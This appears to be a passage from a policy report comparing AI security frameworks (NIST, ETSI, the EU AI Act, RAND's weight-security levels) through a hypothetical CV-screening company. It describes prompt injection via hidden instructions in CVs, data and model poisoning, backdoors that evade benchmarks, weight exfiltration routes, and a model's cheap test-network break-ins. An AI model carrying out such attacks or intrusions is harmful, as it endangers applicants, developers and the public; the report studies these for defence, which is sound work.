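DoD describes its guide as tailoring guidance and best practice, and lets its organisations decide how to meet the underlying requirements. In December 2025, Congress required a policy as well. Section 1512 of the annual defence act for the 2026 fiscal year gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a cyber security policy for the department's AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* says the policy must cover, among other things, security throughout a system's life, industry standards, staff training and protection against AI-specific threats. Congress also asked for a full report on the threats and security measures by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

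Section 1513 covers AI that the department buys. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it requires a security framework that weighs the cost of each requirement against its benefit. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then write the framework into its purchasing rules and its cyber security certification programme for contractors. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department would have to comply. Suppliers could then no longer treat AI security as optional, and a supplier that also sold CV screeners to private companies might give those companies the same protections.

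### Unfinished drafts and a new name

NIST's overlays are behind schedule. NIST hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to between April and June 2026. It planned to finish the whole series, which would also cover generative AI, AI agents and AI developers, in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still listed the January outline as its latest draft.

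A related project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is also unfinished. The preliminary draft applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The framework describes results an organisation should achieve, such as detecting an attack, and the overlays help the organisation choose the controls to achieve them.

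The comment period for that draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no later draft. The newer publications are workshop reports. In one, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report that participants wanted consistent terms for AI, more specific risk-based guidance, and a profile that would stay stable over time.

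An executive order of 29 September 2026 has since required federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI". The profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, and the overlays are now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Despite the new name, the overlays' planned uses still include ordinary predictive models, not only exceptionally capable systems. NIST hasn't altered its earlier documents, so anyone looking for the guidance has to search under both names.

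Megas and colleagues note that federal agencies may use the ideas in the draft profile before NIST completes it, while existing requirements stay in force. The CV company can also use the draft overlay now, if it puts the ordinary moderate controls in place first and treats the January samples as suggestions to test.

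## The ETSI baseline standard and the EU AI Act

A voluntary standard from ETSI, a European standards body, sets the same minimum security requirements for all deployed AI systems. The EU's AI Act makes security a legal duty, but only for systems with uses that lawmakers consider high-risk. Recruitment is one of those uses, so both documents matter to the CV company.

### From a British code to a European standard

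The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems and builds on the 2023 international guidelines. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan to write a code and then submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. Becoming a European Standard changed the document's status more than its content. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Most of the provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) match those in the UK Code almost word for word. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK government planned to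 update its Code to match the new standard.

In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that skips a "should" can still conform to the standard, but one that skips a "shall" can't. The 13 principles contain 72 separate provisions, a total that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* also gives for the April version. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should":

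| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
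| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase of the ETSI standard with more recommendations than requirements. ETSI requires the organisation running a system to keep logs, but only recommends that it analyse them. It also only recommends security testing after a major update. Leaving that testing optional is a weakness, because retraining can change behaviour that was previously safe. The US Defense Department is stricter and requires its teams to retest a model even after a serious fix to the server it runs on.

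### Developers, operators and data custodians

ETSI divides the work among three main roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys or maintains it. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity.

If the CV company bought a finished screener from a vendor, the vendor, as developer, would have to test the screener before release and tell the company about any threats it couldn't resolve. The company, as system operator, would have to pass those warnings on to its recruiters and run its own tests before deployment, which could catch problems the vendor missed.

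The company in this example adapted a downloaded model, runs it and controls the hiring records, so it has all three roles and loses most of those outside checks. It could recreate some of them internally, for instance by having the head of recruitment act as data custodian and decide which records the engineers may train on. ETSI requires custodians to make sure a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

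The standard is less clear about the applicants. It defines end-users as employees and consumers who use the system, which fits the recruiters. It defines affected entities as people and technologies that the system and its decisions do *not* directly affect. A rejected applicant is directly affected, so on a literal reading applicants belong to neither group, unless uploading a CV counts as using the system. The definition matters because operators have to tell end-users how the operator will use and store their data. Data protection law gives applicants similar rights, but the standard would be better if it named applicants.

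### Four provisions at the CV company

**Threat modelling (adapted).** Developers and operators have to analyse threats and manage the risks, as any software company would. ETSI adapts the list of attacks to consider, which includes poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to work out sensitive facts about its training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in that data. With the CV screener, it could reveal that somebody had once applied for a job at the company using it, which might interest their current employer.

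The company also has to repeat the analysis whenever it adds or changes a setting, and to manage the risk from functions it doesn't need, such as its model's ability to read images when the screener uses only text. The standard only recommends covering AI-specific attacks ("should"). The examples it gives leave out prompt injection, although the introduction lists prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart.

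**Asset tracking (old).** The company has to keep an inventory of its assets and their connections, and control their versions. This is ordinary practice applied to a longer list of assets, and the prompt is the easiest one to forget. If an engineer adds "prefer candidates with recent experience" to the scoring prompt, people returning from parental leave may start to get lower scores. ETSI recommends keeping a log of prompt changes, which the company could use to find and reverse the change in minutes.

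**Supply chain (adapted).** The standard requires secure software supply chain processes, which should cover packages such as LiteLLM. The adaptation is that an operator using a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the document with end-users.

The CV company might explain in its file that no comparable model came with a full record of its training data, and that recruiters read the CVs as well as the scores. It could therefore conform while using a model whose training data it has never seen. The company also has to re-run evaluations on the released model. These evaluations could expose an exaggerated accuracy claim but would probably miss a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored normally on general benchmarks.

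**Testing.** Security testing before release and before deployment is long-established. The new part is checking whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct its training data or gain unintended influence over the system. A model trained on old CVs might repeat details from them, whereas a payroll program's correct answers don't usually reveal last year's salaries. To check for leaked data, the company could search a few thousand summaries for the names of past applicants. To check for unintended influence, it could score pairs of CVs that differ only in a hidden instruction. Both checks and the use of independent testers are recommended but not required, so an engineer who built the screener could run all the required tests alone.

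### What a pass would and would not show

Another ETSI document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. Without an agreed method, two competent assessors could reach different results. For example, the standard requires developers to give confidential model weights "proportionate protections". One assessor might accept an encrypted disk and a short list of authorised users, while another might want a separate network.

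A pass would prove more for some provisions than for others. An assessor can check whether a developer has released hashes for its model files, or whether private training data is on the scoring server, where the standard forbids it. It is harder to judge whether a threat analysis was sound. The hardest provision requires systems to be designed and built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current language model could meet a literal reading of this requirement, because none reliably separates instructions from data. Elsewhere ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The standard sets no figure for how much resistance is enough, so an assessor would have to decide.

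A pass would be reasonable evidence that the company knows what it owns, restricts access, has assessed its suppliers and has a plan for incidents. Those measures would have prevented or limited much of the damage to Ray's users. A pass would not show how often hidden instructions succeed, whether the downloaded model contains a backdoor, or whether the protection is strong enough for a system used to decide who gets an interview.

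The result would also go out of date. ETSI (2026) considers one-off audits insufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining, so in January it announced a further specification, TS 104 008, which describes automated, continuing assessment. The CV company could do this by scoring a fixed set of manipulated CVs after every retraining and recording the results. This would show whether the model had become easier to manipulate in a known way, but it would not find attacks missing from the test set.

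### Why Article 15 covers the CV screener

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. If a company used the same model to summarise its meetings, that system would not be high-risk.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The system has to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its protection has to cover five AI-specific problems:

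| Problem named in Article 15 | Example at the CV company |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A coaching agency pays a recruiter to enter false ratings |
| Model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training | The downloaded model already contains a backdoor |
| Inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant hides instructions in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Somebody recovers past applicants' details from the summaries |
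| Model flaws | The model gives extreme scores to CVs in an unusual layout, and applicants learn to exploit it |

The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The CV company built its screener for its own use, so it counts as both the provider and the user. For recruitment systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, without an outside body. The company would write the technical documentation, check its own system against the Act and sign the declaration.

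### The Joint Research Centre's four principles

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, explained how providers could meet this duty while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, set out four principles:

1. The requirement applies to the whole AI system. A model is an essential part, but so are the databases, interfaces and networks around it.
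2. The provider has to carry out a security risk assessment, which works out what each component must do for the whole system to be secure.
3. Securing the system takes a continuous effort that combines proven security practice with controls made for AI.
4. The methods for securing AI models have limits, and some models may not be ready for high-risk uses unless other parts of the system make up for their weaknesses.

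Under the first principle, the company can't excuse an open database by pointing to a well-tested model. It can, however, compensate for a model that follows hidden instructions with safeguards elsewhere in the system, such as restricted outputs and review by a recruiter.

The fourth principle is a warning that this may not be enough. David C gave a similar warning about prompt injection two years later. A screening model that suggests the order in which recruiters read applications could plausibly meet Article 15. The same model would be much harder to defend if it rejected people automatically, because nothing outside the model would correct a manipulated score. But the provider makes the decision, and it has already paid for the system and wants to use it.

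### The legal criticism

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds that the Act's wording leaves important questions open. Article 15 uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both, so a provider can't easily tell which research results apply to which legal duty. The Act also doesn't define what it means to perform "consistently", or set a measure for an "appropriate" level.

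The coaching agency illustrates the difficulty. The agency is a third party, but the recruiter who entered the false ratings had permission to enter ratings. The case could be an attack under the security paragraph or a data quality problem under another article. The company is responsible either way, but it might use different standards and tests depending on how it classifies the case.

Accuracy and security can also conflict, for example when a filter that blocks system commands rejects a database administrator's CV. Article 15 requires both but gives no rule for balancing them.

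The natural reply is that one article has to cover credit scoring, border control and surgical robots, so the detail belongs in technical standards that experts can revise. Nolte, Rateike and Finck largely accept this, since they offer their analysis to the people writing the standards, guidelines and benchmarks. The strength of their criticism therefore depends on whether those documents are published in time and settle the open questions.

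### A late standard and a new date

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply.

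The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The security standard was still unfinished when the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes EN 18286 as covering quality management.

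The delay is one reason the law changed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, says that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The CV company therefore has about a year before Article 15 applies to it.

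The draft security standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). German organisations had until 15 July to respond, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The text in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) follows Article 15 closely. A provider describes how and where its system operates, then identifies the AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For each of the five problems in Article 15, it selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It then tests the system against acceptance criteria and documents the results.

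The draft partly addresses the concerns of Nolte, Rateike and Finck, because it is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But it lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, as long as the provider justifies the change in its documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable when nobody has a complete remedy for prompt injection, but it may leave the hardest judgements to the provider. The part on generative AI takes up only about a page, compared with about two for data poisoning alone, which is little guidance for a company whose screener is a language model.

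The draft also leaves conventional security to other standards, so it covers only half of the Joint Research Centre's third principle. Paradox's guessable password would have been outside its scope, and a provider that followed the draft alone could test its model carefully and still have an insecure login page.

EN 304 223 covers more of ordinary cyber security practice, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Following it would give the company useful evidence for its compliance file, but no legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

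On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards will in effect determine what "appropriate" means for people such as job applicants, who are unlikely to sit on the committees that write them.

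### The link with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general security law for hardware and software products. Makers have had to meet its reporting obligations since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Its main requirements are due to apply in December 2027.

A vendor that sells a CV screener could fall under both laws. To reduce the duplication, the July amendment added a paragraph to the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A high-risk system within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the security part of Article 15 if it satisfies three conditions in that law:

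- the product meets the law's essential security requirements;
- the maker's process for handling vulnerabilities meets them too;
- the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

Under the last condition, a vendor with strong passwords and prompt updates would still have to show that its screener resists poisoned data and manipulated CVs. Accuracy and robustness also remain separate duties.

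The CV company probably can't use this route, because it built the screener for itself and doesn't sell it. Vendors will have standards for the ordinary half of the work, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A company with an in-house system can follow the same standards, but it may not get the same legal benefit.

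### One minimum or duties scaled by use

The two approaches treat similar systems quite differently:

| System | ETSI's standard | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CV screener | The same 72 provisions | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Factory model that predicts when presses will fail | The same 72 provisions | Does not apply directly, because presses are machinery |
| Tool that summarises the company's meetings | The same 72 provisions | Does not apply |

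The factory model is a difficult case for the Act. Under the US method, it needed stronger controls than the CV screener because a false reading could kill an operator. The Act covers the screener automatically because of what it is used for. But the July amendment leaves AI in machinery to the EU's machinery rules instead of applying Article 15 to it directly. Even those rules might not cover a model that only schedules repairs for presses already in the factory.

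A minimum standard for everyone avoids these boundary problems. It also protects against attackers who enter through an unimportant system. If the meeting tool shares a network with the training server, an intruder who breaks into the tool may be able to reach the hiring records. The minimum standard also applies to a model's publisher before anyone knows whether a customer will use the model for recruitment.

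Article 15 applies to that publisher only indirectly. Under the amended Act, a supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Publishers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This could give the CV company a legal basis for asking about training data, although a company that only downloaded a file may struggle to get the publisher to sign an agreement.

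A common minimum is limited by what a small firm with a harmless tool can afford. ETSI therefore requires "proportionate" protections and lets operators consider cost when they choose controls, so the strength of those controls still depends on each organisation's risk analysis. An organisation can also ignore the standard.

The Act is legally binding, backed by fines, and concentrates its requirements where a failure could damage somebody's livelihood. Smaller companies can use a simplified documentation form and keep their quality management proportionate to their size. These allowances don't permit weaker security, because the amended text still requires smaller companies to respect the "degree of rigour" and level of protection needed for compliance.

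It makes sense for the CV company to start with ETSI's provisions now, since they cover the ordinary security that prEN 18282 leaves out, and to add the draft's AI-specific tests before December 2027. It should also treat some of ETSI's recommendations as requirements. Independent testing would partly make up for the company assessing itself under the Act, and retesting after each retraining would help it show that the screener stays secure throughout its life, as Article 15 requires.

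## Security levels for model weights

The AI Act sets security duties according to a system's purpose, and NIST sets baselines according to the harm a failure would do. For the weights of the strongest models, developers and governments often use a scheme in which the developer first decides which attackers it must keep out, then adopts the controls that should stop them.

### Why stolen weights are a special case

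A developer can't take back stolen weights, whereas most break-ins leave something the victim can repair, such as a password or a database. The thief can copy the weights and run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Anyone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the training cost. The weights of a leading model have leaked at least once, when Meta's language model appeared online in 2023.

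Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders. Suppose a theft would cost the developer €500 million in lost business and everyone else €20 billion, because the thief uses the model to attack hospitals and banks. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the developer's own expected loss is €5 million a year, but the total is €205 million. A developer that counted only its own losses would spend far too little on security. RAND's lead author, Nevo, similarly argues in slides for a talk, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that market forces alone won't solve the problem, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

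The 1% chance of theft is an invented figure, and too few thefts are known to replace it with a measured rate, so an expected-loss estimate is a poor guide here. NIST's impact levels don't require a theft rate, but their top rating is "high", so a factory press and a model that could help cause a catastrophe can receive the same rating.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined five classes of attacker, and a security level to match each one:

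| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One, with limited skills | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten, experienced | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
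| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND words its level 5 definition more cautiously than the others. A level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, whereas systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop their attackers.

RAND also lists 38 routes to the weights. Some are specific to AI, such as malicious machine-learning packages, but most would be familiar to any security team, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, hidden listening devices and armed break-ins. With help from the experts, RAND scored how likely each class of attacker is to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points.

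| Route | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND used the scores to help decide the level at which each control belongs. In general, a defence against an attack route starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that route, so defences against trickery start at level 1 and defences against bribery at level 3. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, which led to some exceptions. For example, background checks appear at level 3, although planted candidates only become a likely threat at level 4.

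Each score covers a single attempt. If an amateur has a 50% chance of tricking somebody each time, three independent attempts give them an 87.5% chance of at least one success.

### RAND's main recommendations

A developer with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer or from a forgotten copy on a test server. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights in a few monitored places, give fewer people access, run an insider threat programme and pay outside teams to attack the system. It also recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks, a protection that the products available in 2024 lacked.

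From level 3, developers also need independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, because stronger attackers are likely to know more flaws that nobody has reported.

Weights have one advantage over most secrets, which is their size. One of RAND's options at level 3 lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits what can leave the server, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. Take a model of one terabyte that uses 16 bits per weight. A thief could shrink each weight to 4 bits and probably still have a useful model, which leaves 250 gigabytes to copy:

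250,000,000 kilobytes / 400 kilobytes per hour = 625,000 hours, or about 71 years

The limit has to cover all users combined. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take the 250 gigabytes in five months. At level 4, hardware limits the total across every connection, for example to 5% of the weights' size a year, so the same theft would take five years.

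Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### One route from the lowest level to the highest

Each level includes all the controls below it. For stolen employee credentials, the main additions are:

| Level | What RAND adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Passwords with a minimum length, often eight characters; a second login step, usually a text message or an app; a log of who opened the weights |
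| 2 | Hardware security keys for any access to the weights, with a new check after about a minute; access only through the company's own network; practice phishing attacks on staff |
| 3 | No direct reading of the weights in ordinary work; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; at most 20 people able to copy the weights; outside testers who start with an employee's login |
| 4 | A wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code around the weights; logs that nobody can edit; automatic checks on every device before it connects |
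| 5 | Weights on an isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware; nobody alone with the system; no way to recover a lost key; physical protection for staff with access |

At level 1, an attacker who gets an engineer to type a password into a fake login page can ask for the text-message code on the same page and get in. At level 2, this fails because a hardware key responds only to the genuine site. A more capable attacker might take over the engineer's laptop and wait for a real login. At level 3, that login gives access only to a restricted interface, and changing the interface requires a second person's approval.

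An attacker who controls two engineers' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The 24-hour wait at level 4 gives colleagues time to notice. At level 5, most work on the weights happens in person, so the attacker usually has no remote session to take over and would have to threaten or recruit an engineer. This is why RAND adds bodyguards and supervision.

The first two levels mainly make credentials harder to steal. From level 3, the developer assumes that an attacker has already stolen credentials or is an employee, and limits what the attacker can do with those credentials.

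### Comparison with industrial security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It also ranks protection by the attacker, on four levels:

1. casual or accidental misuse;
2. deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation;
3. sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and motivation who know industrial systems;
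4. sophisticated attacks by people with the same knowledge, extensive resources and high motivation.

RAND cites the IEC 62443 series as an example of a framework that favours clear requirements over flexibility, and places its own levels closer to that type. It doesn't say that it took its levels from the series. Both frameworks involve choosing an attacker and then looking up the controls.

Under IEC 62443, an industrial operator divides its plant into zones and chooses a security level for each. Within a zone, it can set different levels for different needs, such as data integrity and availability, much like the separate ratings in CNSSI 1253. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, so a developer at level 4 could still train on poisoned data. RAND describes its attackers by staff, time and money, which makes them easier to picture than IEC 62443's "moderate resources". IEC 62443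 is a formal standard, while RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The industrial standard also distinguishes between the security level an operator wants, the level a product can support and the level the finished system achieves. AI developers would make their announcements clearer by drawing the same distinction.

### What developers have promised and reached

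Leading developers publish safety frameworks that say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy uses Anthropic's own scale, and its ASL-3 standard is mainly meant to stop attackers without state backing. Within a month of publishing it, Anthropic announced that ASL-3 protections were in place for Claude Opus 4.

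Anthropic changed the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if the required protections weren't ready. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections still apply and must now cover insiders, while RAND's level 4 appears in the company's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic has therefore not promised to reach level 4 alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has a section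 on external review of the company's risk reports.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's scale. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its own "High" and "Critical" standards, so outsiders couldn't easily compare its commitments with the others.

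On 4 December 2026, a Financial Times report on security reviews made public outside ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies "at or just below" RAND's level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both below level 3. The difference matters because a company just below the level may be vulnerable to criminal groups or its own staff. Under either account, neither company could count on stopping a capable state. The ratings don't directly contradict Anthropic's claim to meet ASL-3, because ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 have different requirements.

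The public shouldn't have to rely on unnamed sources for this. A later RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It concluded that an effective system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks, and penalties. The five levels are a first version of the requirements, but they don't provide the other three.

### Draft standards

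In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for the highest level. The task force is a non-profit group that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft is an overlay on NIST's control catalogue and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

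The developer would do its research on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the strongest models and run only approved code. A physical limit on bandwidth would slow any theft. Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. The buildings would follow parts of the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

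Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data. They also note that current AI chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for instance, relies on the host computer's processor for part of its protection.

Work on lower levels and on data centres is also at an early stage. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework for an AI data centre security standard. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft study of threats and gaps, for comment. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven set of controls, such as NIST's high baseline, until a dedicated standard exists, and recording where AI hardware needs something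 different.

### How well anyone can know the attacker

The levels depend on estimates of what attackers can do, and states hide their best methods. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The estimates also go out of date, and the 2024 scores may now be too low for the weaker classes of attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins to the undefended Zero Energy test network cost a median of $168 each, well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attacker.

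RAND presents the classes as points on a continuous scale and the levels as a rough guide. That is a fair reply as long as somebody keeps updating the scores. Many of the controls at the higher levels also depend less on the estimates. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave the building works the same way whether the attacker got in through a bribe or an unknown software flaw. But a developer that claims level 4 or 5 still relies on a judgement that experts disagree about.

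### Whether the highest level is worth the delay

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Level 5 would also slow research. On an isolated network of the kind RAND describes, no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave by any route. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their own limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

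Supporters reply that a developer can design the buildings and influence chip makers' plans now, and decide later whether to put its researchers behind the barrier. Better interfaces could also let researchers do much of their work without direct access to the weights.

The reply depends on timing. Thiergart and colleagues mainly want level 5 for companies close to automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the protection might arrive just in time or a year late. A developer without it would have to delay the model or accept the risk.

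### Open weights and copying without theft

Secrecy has no value for a model that anyone can download. RAND excludes such models for this reason and says the decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify restricting access. Publishers of open models still need to protect the official file from tampering.

The objection is harder to answer if open models soon match the secret ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's use of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the US.

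Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on another model's answers, to catch up without stealing its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, but regards the AI-specific defences as less reliable than most of its other measures.

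Research techniques are harder to protect than model weights because they can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five security levels to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need only an eighth as much computing power after two years.

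Securing weights therefore preserves a lead for a limited time, which can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, even a six-month lead would let defenders use it to fix many of them before attackers have a similar model. The case for level 5 is weaker if an open equivalent is only weeks away.

### What the CV screener needs

The CV company's weights are a fine-tuned copy of a public model, so a thief would gain little general capability. The company needs to protect what its own training added, because a thief might recover details of past applicants from the weights, or test hidden instructions on an exact copy of the screener. Both would be serious for the people concerned, but neither could cause a catastrophe.

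The likely attackers are amateurs, criminals looking for easy targets and a dishonest or angry employee. Level 2 protects against the first two, but RAND warns that it doesn't cover insiders. The company could add a few measures from level 3, such as letting only a few people copy the model file and requiring a second person to approve changes to the scoring code.

Meeting all of level 3 would be out of proportion for the CV company, which might have two engineers. RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people at that level and about 100 at level 4. Limits on outgoing data would also help the company much less. If its model has 8 billion weights, a 4-bit copy takes up 4 gigabytes, and an attacker sending out 400 kilobytes an hour could steal it in about 14 months, compared with 71 years for the terabyte model.

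Tampering with the model's weights is a bigger risk to the company than theft. RAND's security levels don't measure protection against tampering, so the company should keep NIST's moderate baseline as its main guide and use the levels only to decide who can copy the model.

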